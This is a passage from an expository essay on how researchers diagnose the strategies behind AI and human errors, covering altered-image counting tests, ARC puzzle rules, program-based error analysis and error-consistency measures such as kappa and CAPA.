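Errors in plain arithmetic can form a pattern even without such a trap. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), language models struggle particularly with the middle digits of an answer. In 123 × 456 = 56,088, the final 8 follows from 3 × 6 and a rough estimate gives the leading 5, but the digits between them depend on carrying. A model that matches patterns at the two ends would make most of its errors in the middle, but so would a pupil who knows the method and sometimes forgets to carry.

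Analogy puzzles offer a similar test to sums in base 9. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a study in which Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models such puzzles with altered alphabets. Some alphabets had their letters reordered, and others replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, but the models did substantially worse.

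If t and w swap places in the alphabet, the right answer becomes pqrw, but a model that uses the ordinary order will still answer pqrt. An alphabet of symbols has no familiar order, so errors there can't come from using the ordinary one. The models did worse with both the reordered and symbol alphabets, so at least some of their errors probably came from a more general difficulty with unfamiliar sequences.

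Tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe, have the same structure. In a standard item, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and someone who can't see inside should believe the label. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, still answered that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate. A model that has learned how such stories usually end would make this mistake, but so would a reader who understood beliefs and missed the word "transparent". The item therefore needs a check question, such as whether the person can see the popcorn.

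### A dog with five legs

The clearest recent tests of this kind are of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models scored 100% on questions about the unaltered pictures and 17% on the altered ones. Vo and colleagues had written down the lure for each question in advance, and 76% of all the answers matched it.

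They then removed the backgrounds, since a background might prompt a model to recognise the subject and give the usual number. Lure answers became much less common, but right answers rose by only about half as much. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models, with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The table breaks down the models' answers to the altered pictures.

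| | Right | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, with background | 17% | 76% | 7% |
| Vo and colleagues, background removed | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 50% | 39% | 11% |

The other wrong answers in the second row suggest that the models were also poor at counting. The lure hid this problem when the background was present, because a model can't miscount if it gives the usual number without counting.

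In the newer test, the models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors. Each question had four options, so random errors would have landed on the usual number about a third of the time. When the questions had no options, accuracy was 46.8% and the models gave the usual number in 39.3% of all answers, which is 74% of their errors. This suggests that seeing the usual number among the options was not the main cause of these errors.

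High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model from Google, got 64.6% on the altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues also let four models reason before answering, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about four percentage points.

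The models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part missing, but for only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A missing leg may be easier to overlook than an extra one.

### Are the altered questions fair?

Ambiguity can explain only a small part of the models' errors on altered pictures. People who defend the models often reply that altered questions are harder, ambiguous or unfair. For example, asking how many legs "this animal" has could be a question about dogs in general. When Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%.

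Human answers can show whether a question is clear. In the same study, people scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, but each answer scored was the majority vote of 25 people. If each person had been right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still have been right about 98% of the time. The scores therefore show that the pictures were clear enough, but one person looking for a few seconds might still make mistakes often.

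Some of the earlier pictures were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure, according to Vo and colleagues. To compare models with people fairly, researchers need to know which wrong answers people gave, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. If people under time pressure also answered "four" for a five-legged dog, models giving that answer would be weaker evidence that they differ from people, although it would still suggest that both had relied on what they knew about dogs.

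It is often impossible to make an altered question exactly as hard as the original. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10. The difficulty can also depend on the method. In another of their tasks, GPT-4 had to name a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Someone who remembers the tune as a series of steps on a scale can name the note directly, but someone who remembers it in one key must recall the note and then convert it. The second method makes the altered question harder, and using it also suggests that the tune was learned in only one key.

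The best answer to this objection is to keep the task the same and change only whether the cue favours the right answer. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. Counting 29 letters can't be much harder than counting 30, but the number 30 is more common in text.

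### When the right answer is improbable text

The letter-counting result comes from a line of research that predicted language models' errors from how they learn, which is mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training would affect even tasks with one definite answer, and that models would make more errors when that answer was an unlikely piece of text.

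GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when the answer was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Each task uses the same procedure for both kinds of answer, so the number of steps can't explain the gap.

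The mistake to expect here is likely-sounding text, and some of GPT-4's wrong answers clearly fit that description. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30. When it only had to swap certain neighbouring words in a jumbled sentence, it rearranged the other words into something closer to English. It decoded a message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

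Such errors also cast doubt on some of the right answers. If GPT-4 tends to answer "30" whenever there are about thirty letters, its 97% accuracy on lists of exactly 30 letters is little evidence that it counted them.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did better but showed the same tendency. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy at decoding ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Earlier models had also done worse on rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order. o1-preview initially did almost equally well on common and rare versions, but its scores were so high that there was little room for a difference. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order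 than in reverse.

Even when there are almost no errors to study, the amount of text generated before the answer can reveal a difference between tasks. The model scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it wrote far more text before answering in the second task.

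## What do answers to abstract puzzles reveal about the rule a model used?

Researchers built the tests with altered pictures and unusual number bases around a suspected cue, so they could work out in advance which wrong answer the cue would produce. This is harder when a solver has to discover a rule from a few examples, because the examples usually fit more rules than anyone can list. Researchers have instead asked models to state their rule, or worked backwards from a wrong answer to a rule that would produce it.

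### Puzzles with a billion possible answers

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid (the test input) and produce the whole output grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas that people are born with or learn early, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes.

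As with children's written sums, we can learn more about the solver's rule from a wrong grid than from a wrong multiple-choice answer. There are a billion (10⁹) ways to fill a 3 × 3 grid with ten colours, so random slips would hardly ever produce a particular grid that differs from the right answer in many cells.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) shows how much a free-form answer can reveal. The benchmark has 160 fairly easy puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", with three test inputs per puzzle. One puzzle required the solver to copy an object into a blue rectangle. One person copied it correctly but deleted the original, and so had evidently understood most of the rule. The leading ARC program of the time gave an answer with no sign of copying.

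Right answers are less informative than wrong ones. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that in a few of their puzzles the right output is a copy of the test input, so a solver that copies the input whenever it is stuck would get those right.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 of these test inputs to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The text version used the digits 0 to 9 for the colours. Each model had to give the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers called a rule *intended* if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, *unintended* if it fitted the example pairs in some other way, and *incorrect* if it didn't fit them.

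In one puzzle, the test input is a row of colours and the right output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, put them in ascending order and take the second, or the only one if there was no second. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer for the test input. The table applies both rules to some invented rows.

| Row of colours | Middle colour (intended) | Claude's rule |
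|---|---|---|
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 2 5 7 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |

The digits are arbitrary labels, so their numerical order is a cue unrelated to the middle of a row. The last row is a diagnostic item, and 4 is its lure. Both rules gave the same answer on Claude's test input, so Claude's answer counted as correct.

The next table shows how often this happened when the models worked from text and could run Python code. The last three columns are percentages of the right answers.

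| | Right answers | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. It therefore seems to have found the intended rule less often than people did.

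The size of that gap is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to classify. Excluding them raises the human figure to 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since a person who writes a vague sentence may still have had the right idea, but a smaller gap is still possible.

The wrong answers are stronger evidence that the unintended rules were shortcuts. In 52% of o3's wrong answers, its rule fitted all the examples but was not the intended one. Combined with the table, this figure implies that o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule (264 of 275 cases), but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples (76 of 137). Part of this gap may be because the puzzles that invite odd rules are also harder,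 but a gap is what one would expect if the unintended rules relied on a cue.

One objection is that people saw coloured pictures while the models saw digits. People might also use the order of the digits if they saw them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores don't support that conclusion regardless of how people would treat digits.

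They also replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &, and gave the original ARC puzzles to a later model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. This suggests that GPT-5.2 relied partly on the digits, but the symbols may just be harder to process. A better test would keep the digits and swap which colours they stand for. A rule based on the order of the digits would then produce specific, predictable wrong answers.

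### Can we trust the stated rule?

A model may state a rule it did not use. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model, including 98% for o3 with text. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answer, but a model could still have arrived at the grid in some other way and then described it.

One answer also doesn't show that a model consistently uses the same kind of rule. When the team ran 48 of the test inputs three times, the models' rules fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall proportions hardly changed, so the results are a better guide to how often a model uses unintended rules than to how it handles any one puzzle.

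Classifying the rules also required human judgement. Four team members independently classified 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. That is good agreement, but a rule that matches the intended one except for an unnecessary condition could reasonably be classified either way.

When o3 saw the puzzles as images instead of digits, its score fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, but the share of tasks in which it stated the intended rule fell less, from about 57% to 40.0%. About half of the intended rules it stated for images came with a wrong grid. It often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so difficulty reading the images hid some of its ability. Yet 30% of its right answers to images came with unintended or incorrect rules. The image score therefore overstated o3's ability on some puzzles and understated it on others.

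The original study doesn't allow the same comparison for people, because it asked them for a rule only after a right answer. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) asked people to explain their wrong answers too, on different grid puzzles based on things like melting ice. Having the right idea and getting the right grid were only moderately correlated (0.39). People, too, seem quite often to understand a puzzle but get the grid wrong, or to get the grid right without understanding the puzzle.

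The three models date from 2025, and newer ones solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write its rule as a program, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share it solved. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that passed each task 90% of the time independently would pass all five only 59% of the time. But the models also often contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs, so a model that states the right rule may not use it in other tasks.

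### Working backwards from a wrong answer

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) look for a small change to a correct program that makes it produce a given wrong answer, so they don't have to rely on what people or models say about themselves. Earlier researchers looked for "bugs" in children's arithmetic in much the same way, but here a language model suggests the changes, so nobody has to list the bugs beforehand.

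The team began with wrong answers that more than 1,700 people gave to ARC puzzles. They removed answers that probably didn't come from a wrong rule, such as blank grids, copies of the input, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells. They also needed a correct program for each puzzle, written in a simple language with 160 operations such as "rotate" or "find the most common colour".

They then gave a language model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. The model made 15 attempts per wrong answer, five each with limits of two, four and eight changed lines. A computer deleted any lines that no longer affected the result and ran each altered program on the test input. The team kept a program only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

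In one puzzle, the correct program colours every shape blue except the least common one, which it colours red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. This rule is a shortcut based on position, like those Krechevsky's rats used, and the researchers had not suspected it before they found it.

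The method found at least one program for 49% of people's wrong answers. LeGris and colleagues also tested it on two openly available reasoning models, and it explained 52% of the errors of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 54% to 63% of those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. So about half of the errors match what a slightly altered version of the right rule would produce. The rest may come from very different rules, rules that need more changes, or no consistent rule.

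A program that reproduces an error is still a rule found after the fact, because the language model saw the wrong answer before suggesting any changes. The limit on changes makes it harder to fit an arbitrary wrong answer. Testing the method on random wrong grids would show how often it can explain those too.

### Testing the method on errors with a known cause

LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 errors they had created by altering correct programs in one to three places. With a limit of three changes, the method found a program that reproduced the error in 99% of cases. But it identified the exact alteration in only about two-thirds of cases, and the right category of error in 76%.

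The wrong categories arise mainly because different alterations can produce the same grid. Suppose a rule expands single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new colour, but in the wrong answer the centre of each square keeps its old colour. The solver may have recoloured only the background cells around the centre, or drawn the outline of the square and forgotten to fill it in. People's wrong answers had a median of two matching programs each, so this ambiguity arises in practice.

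The check was also easy, because the team made the errors with the same kind of small change that the method searches for. People's real errors may have arisen in other ways, so the 76% is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

### Simpler rules and the wrong feature

The altered programs tended to be shorter than the correct ones, partly because the method can replace or delete lines but cannot add any. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers. On the puzzles with correct programs written by people, the programs for correct answers came out 5.2% shorter than the originals, and those for wrong answers 19.1% shorter. The bias doesn't explain the difference of about 14 percentage points, which might arise because people settle for simpler rules.

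This control accounts for the trimming but not the missing half of the errors. A person who used a rule more complicated than the right one would usually be in that half, because the method can't build longer programs. This matters especially for models because Beger and colleagues found that some of o3's unintended rules were far more complicated than the intended ones. In one puzzle, o3 took five steps about repeating rows and columns to describe what amounts to extracting one copy of a pattern. The evidence supports the claim that many errors come from oversimplified rules, but not that most do.

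The most common type of error was *attribute misselection*, the team's term for doing the right thing but basing it on the wrong feature, such as colouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one. A language model sorted the programs into types and put 45% of people's explained errors in this one. Another 12% left out part of the rule, and 22% fitted no category. Many of these errors look like shortcuts in the sense used here, although a solver may also choose the wrong feature through misunderstanding.

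About 21% of people's explained errors matched a rule that fitted some of the examples but not all, like the rule about the rightmost shape. On the puzzles with human-written programs, these rules fitted the first examples more often than the last ones (41% against 17%). People may have settled on a rule early and not checked it against the later examples. Or the puzzles' designers may have put the simpler examples first, so that a rule that ignores a later exception would still fit the early ones.

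Only 1.7% of people's explained errors matched a rule that fitted every example, meaning that the puzzle was ambiguous and the solver's rule was reasonable. The figure for Qwen3.5-27B was 7%, whereas o3's stated rule fitted all the examples in 52% of its wrong answers. The models and puzzles were different, but the method may also explain part of the gap. A search for small changes to a program about objects would probably miss a rule about the order of colour codes, because the two have little in common.

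### More reasoning, different errors

GPT-OSS-120B has settings for how much it reasons before answering, so LeGris and colleagues could compare its errors at three levels of effort. In the table, "extra shortening" is how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those for right answers, in percentage points. The last two columns are shares of the explained errors.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Extra shortening | Rule fits some examples | Fits no error category |
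|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 24.5 | 15% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 21.1 | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 15.3 | 33% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 14.7 | 34% | 10% |

With more reasoning, the model made fewer errors, and its remaining errors came from rules closer to the right one. The trends were similar on the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models had made errors, which suggests that the change wasn't just due to the high-effort model failing only on harder puzzles. On those 56 puzzles, attribute misselection, in which a nearly correct rule uses the wrong feature, rose from 43% of explained errors at low effort to 62% at high effort. Extra reasoning therefore seems to remove the crudest errors first, leaving a larger share of attribute misselections. These are harder to notice because the rule works on many of the usual items.

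The team also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors, based on which operations the altered program added or removed. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers would pick out the model's 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models more often added arithmetic, and people more often skipped a drawing or recolouring step.

The classifiers identified errors from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort 74% to 77% of the time, but they were not reliably better than guessing for Qwen3.5-27B or for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. These two better models also made fewer errors for the classifiers to learn from (about 200 explained errors each, compared with nearly 1,000 at low effort), which alone could have made the task harder. The results therefore don't establish that better models make more humanlike errors.

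### One rule, ten inputs

An unintended rule that works on one test input may fail on the next, so testing a model on more inputs per puzzle should reveal it. Moskvichev's puzzles have only three test inputs each, and they have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles about the same 16 concepts. The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs.

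Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight reasoning models tested, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%, so in about 70% of puzzles it got some inputs right and others wrong. If it had either understood each puzzle completely or failed it completely, it would have solved all ten inputs in about 63% of puzzles.

Faulty puzzles explain little of this. Mondorf and colleagues checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. In 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten inputs was also answered correctly by at least one model.

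Both a shortcut and occasional slips would produce partial success. A model that always had the right rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would solve all ten inputs only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Telling the two apart would require looking at the wrong grids. If a single altered program reproduced all of a model's answers to a puzzle, right and wrong, that would be strong evidence for a shortcut. If each wrong answer needed a different program, slips would be more likely. LeGris's method could work here because the puzzles already come with correct programs.

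A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that too few examples are part of the problem. The team trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle. It solved 17.6% of the test inputs, and solved all ten inputs in only 2% of puzzles. When they trained it on 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77.4% of the same inputs, and all ten in 58.3% of puzzles. Many wrong rules fit three examples, and further examples rule most of them out. More data would also help a network learn in other ways, so the removal of shortcuts can't explain all of the improvement.

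Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the three examples. They measured how often the activity for one puzzle was closer to that for a puzzle sharing a given property than to that for a puzzle without it. Guessing would give 50%. In the layer where the pattern was clearest, the figure was 73% for puzzles with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, 65% for puzzles about the same concept, and 58% for puzzles with the same rule for selecting which objects to change. When the team compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions was still about 72%, so visual similarity explains little of that result.

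This fits the errors that LeGris and colleagues found in the same model. About 64% of its explained errors on the 56 shared puzzles were attribute misselections, in which the action is right but the feature is wrong. A model that represents an action more clearly than the action's target might well make such mistakes. So far this is only a correlation, because Mondorf and colleagues did not change the internal activity to see whether the answers would change.

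## Do systems that fail on the same items share a strategy?

Researchers searched for altered programs to find the rule behind a particular wrong answer, but they can also compare two solvers without knowing either one's rule. If a person and a network recognise objects in the same way, they should have trouble with the same pictures. *Error consistency* measures how much two systems' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

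### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions. A gets 90 right and B gets 80 right, and their results overlap like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| A wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A and B agree on 84 questions, if agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. But two unrelated systems with these accuracies would also agree on most questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.74. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two systems fill:

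κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.38

A κ of 0 means the two systems' errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means both systems miss exactly the same items. A negative κ means they tend to miss different items.

A and B could not have reached a κ of 1. Even if B had missed all ten questions that A missed, B would still have missed ten others, so they would have agreed on 90 questions and κ would have been about 0.62. In general, observed agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. If only one system makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, κ is undefined. κ is therefore of little use on a test where one system gets nearly every question right.

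*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. In its model, B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some questions and answers the rest independently. If A and B are equally accurate, κ is the share of questions on which B copies. If their accuracies differ, the share depends on which one copies. In the example, B would have to copy on 56% of the questions, but A on only 31%. The same κ can therefore stand for rather different amounts of overlap.

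### People and image networks

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted κ from a statistic social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. They compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The table shows results for the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

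| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 |

CORnet-S has feedback loops like those in the brain, and its developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. But its errors were about ten times as similar to an ordinary network's as to people's. On line drawings, the errors of two networks with quite different designs had a κ of 0.79. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks' strategies are fairly similar to each other.

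The low figures for people and networks are partly due to differences in accuracy. If shape counts as the right answer, a network that relies on texture gets most of these pictures wrong, while people get most of them right. With accuracies of 20% and 80%, for instance, κ could not exceed about 0.12. A κ of 0.07 on these pictures may therefore reflect little more than the networks' reliance on texture. Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison, because people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so κ could reach about 0.56. On silhouettes, the networks that did best on ordinary photographs also made errors more like people's.

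Newer networks have overtaken people on some difficult pictures, but their errors still don't match people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested both on photographs distorted in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding them as mosaics or covering them with small stickers. The best model got 67.5% right, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 people, yet κ between models and people stayed below about 0.45. Some models still recognised objects when stickers hid about 92% of them. Li and colleagues suspect that these models used what was left of the background, a shortcut that would make them more accurate than people.

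Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested how 45 models group what they see. The tests included 80 silhouettes that ten people had also identified. The table shows some of the results.

| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (openly available) | 70.0% | 0.45 |
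| Idefics2-8B (openly available) | 82.5% | 0.35 |

Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four had a κ with people that matched the 0.49 between two people. The paper's title claims more than this. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to have a slightly higher κ with people (a rank correlation of 0.38). The pattern reversed among the seven openly available vision-language models, where every model that beat people's accuracy had a lower κ than LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did not. So the study is good evidence that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors are like people's, but it doesn't show that models become less human-like as they improve.

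### How precise is κ?

Eighty silhouettes is a small sample for estimating κ, because a handful of items can change the result considerably. If A and B had shared five errors instead of seven, with the same accuracies, their κ would have been 0.23 instead of 0.38. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.62 for the κ of 0.38, which ranges from a slight overlap to the maximum.

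Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of systems and found that the interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines reported in a well-known 2021 comparison. They recommend testing each system on at least 1,000 items, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

They also reanalysed the data from that comparison, which covered 52 networks. People's errors still resembled other people's more than any network's, which confirmed the main finding. The ranking of the networks was much less certain because each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a popular benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten networks on this measure could have been the second best.

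The differences between individual models in the silhouette study therefore deserve little weight. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human figure, so its κ of 0.59 doesn't show that it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. κ also varied widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81.

### Shared errors without a shared strategy

Even a precise κ would not show that two systems use the same strategy. Geirhos and colleagues describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result.

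Items that are hard for everybody are a more common problem. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two systems each get 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Their overall accuracy is 60%, so the expected agreement is 52%, but they agree on 70% of the items, and κ is about 0.38. This is the same value as in the first example, but here it arises only because both systems do worse on the hard half.

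This matters for the distorted photographs, which ranged from nearly undamaged to almost unrecognisable. Li and colleagues compared each model with one list of human responses to all the photographs, so some of the overlap probably arose because both people and models did worse on the most damaged ones. Calculating κ separately for each level of damage and then averaging, as the 2021 comparison did, removes much of this effect.

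In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of finding answers on the web, all five systems failed the same 244 of 423 questions. These shared failures could come from a common weakness in how the systems search, or from very hard questions.

Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Suppose five of 100 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two good systems are both marked wrong on them. If each system gets 95% of the other questions right, with independent errors, κ is about 0.49. Faulty questions distort κ most when systems are accurate, because they then make up a large share of the remaining errors. They may be rare, however. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, reports a manual check of 532 distinct answers that had been marked wrong, and only three should have been accepted.

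Two systems may also share errors because they receive similarly poor information. Imagen, an image generator, had set a record for human-like errors when researchers used it to classify pictures, with a κ of 0.31. One suggestion was that learning to generate images had made it see more as humans do. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the pictures the same way for an ordinary network, its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures instead raised it to 0.37.

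Nobody had retrained the network, so its errors became more human-like without any change to what it had learned. This is probably because people don't take in much fine detail either when they see a picture for only a fifth of a second. Some of the gain may also have come from accuracy, because κ with people is highest when a network is about as accurate as they are.

The blurring experiment also weakens the claim that systems with the same strategy must make the same errors. The same network applies the same learned rule to sharp and blurred pictures but makes different errors on them. Clear vision is an *auxiliary demand*, something the task requires besides the ability being tested, and a difference in it can hide a shared strategy.

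Random variation can also hide a shared strategy. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models did the same task three times, following tangled paths in pictures. A model's κ with itself ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases. If two different models each had a κ of 0.7 with themselves, a κ of 0.7 between them would be close to the most one could expect. Researchers who report a low κ between two systems should first check how high it is between two runs of one system.

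### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

κ has another weakness, which is that it ignores which wrong answer a system gives. Two models that miss exactly the same 20 questions have a κ of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as κ, but two errors count as agreement only if the answers are identical. It can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option.

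Suppose each question in the example with A and B has four options. Independent systems would both be right on 72% of questions and both be wrong on 2%. They would choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so the expected agreement is about 0.727. If A and B gave the same wrong answer to all seven questions they both missed, CAPA would be 0.41. If they gave different wrong answers to all of them, it would be 0.16. κ is 0.38 in both cases.

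Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Here too, more accurate models agreed more often.

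Asking several models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model (90.5%). A model that marks answers by comparing them with its own will also accept any error it shares. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overestimated less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

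### Shared training, shared shortcuts or hard questions?

Comparing these figures with random choice overstates how closely the models are linked, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of errors and the others 12.5% each, two unrelated models will give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). That is nearly the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. One especially tempting option could produce all of that agreement, and so could different misunderstandings that happen to lead to the same option.

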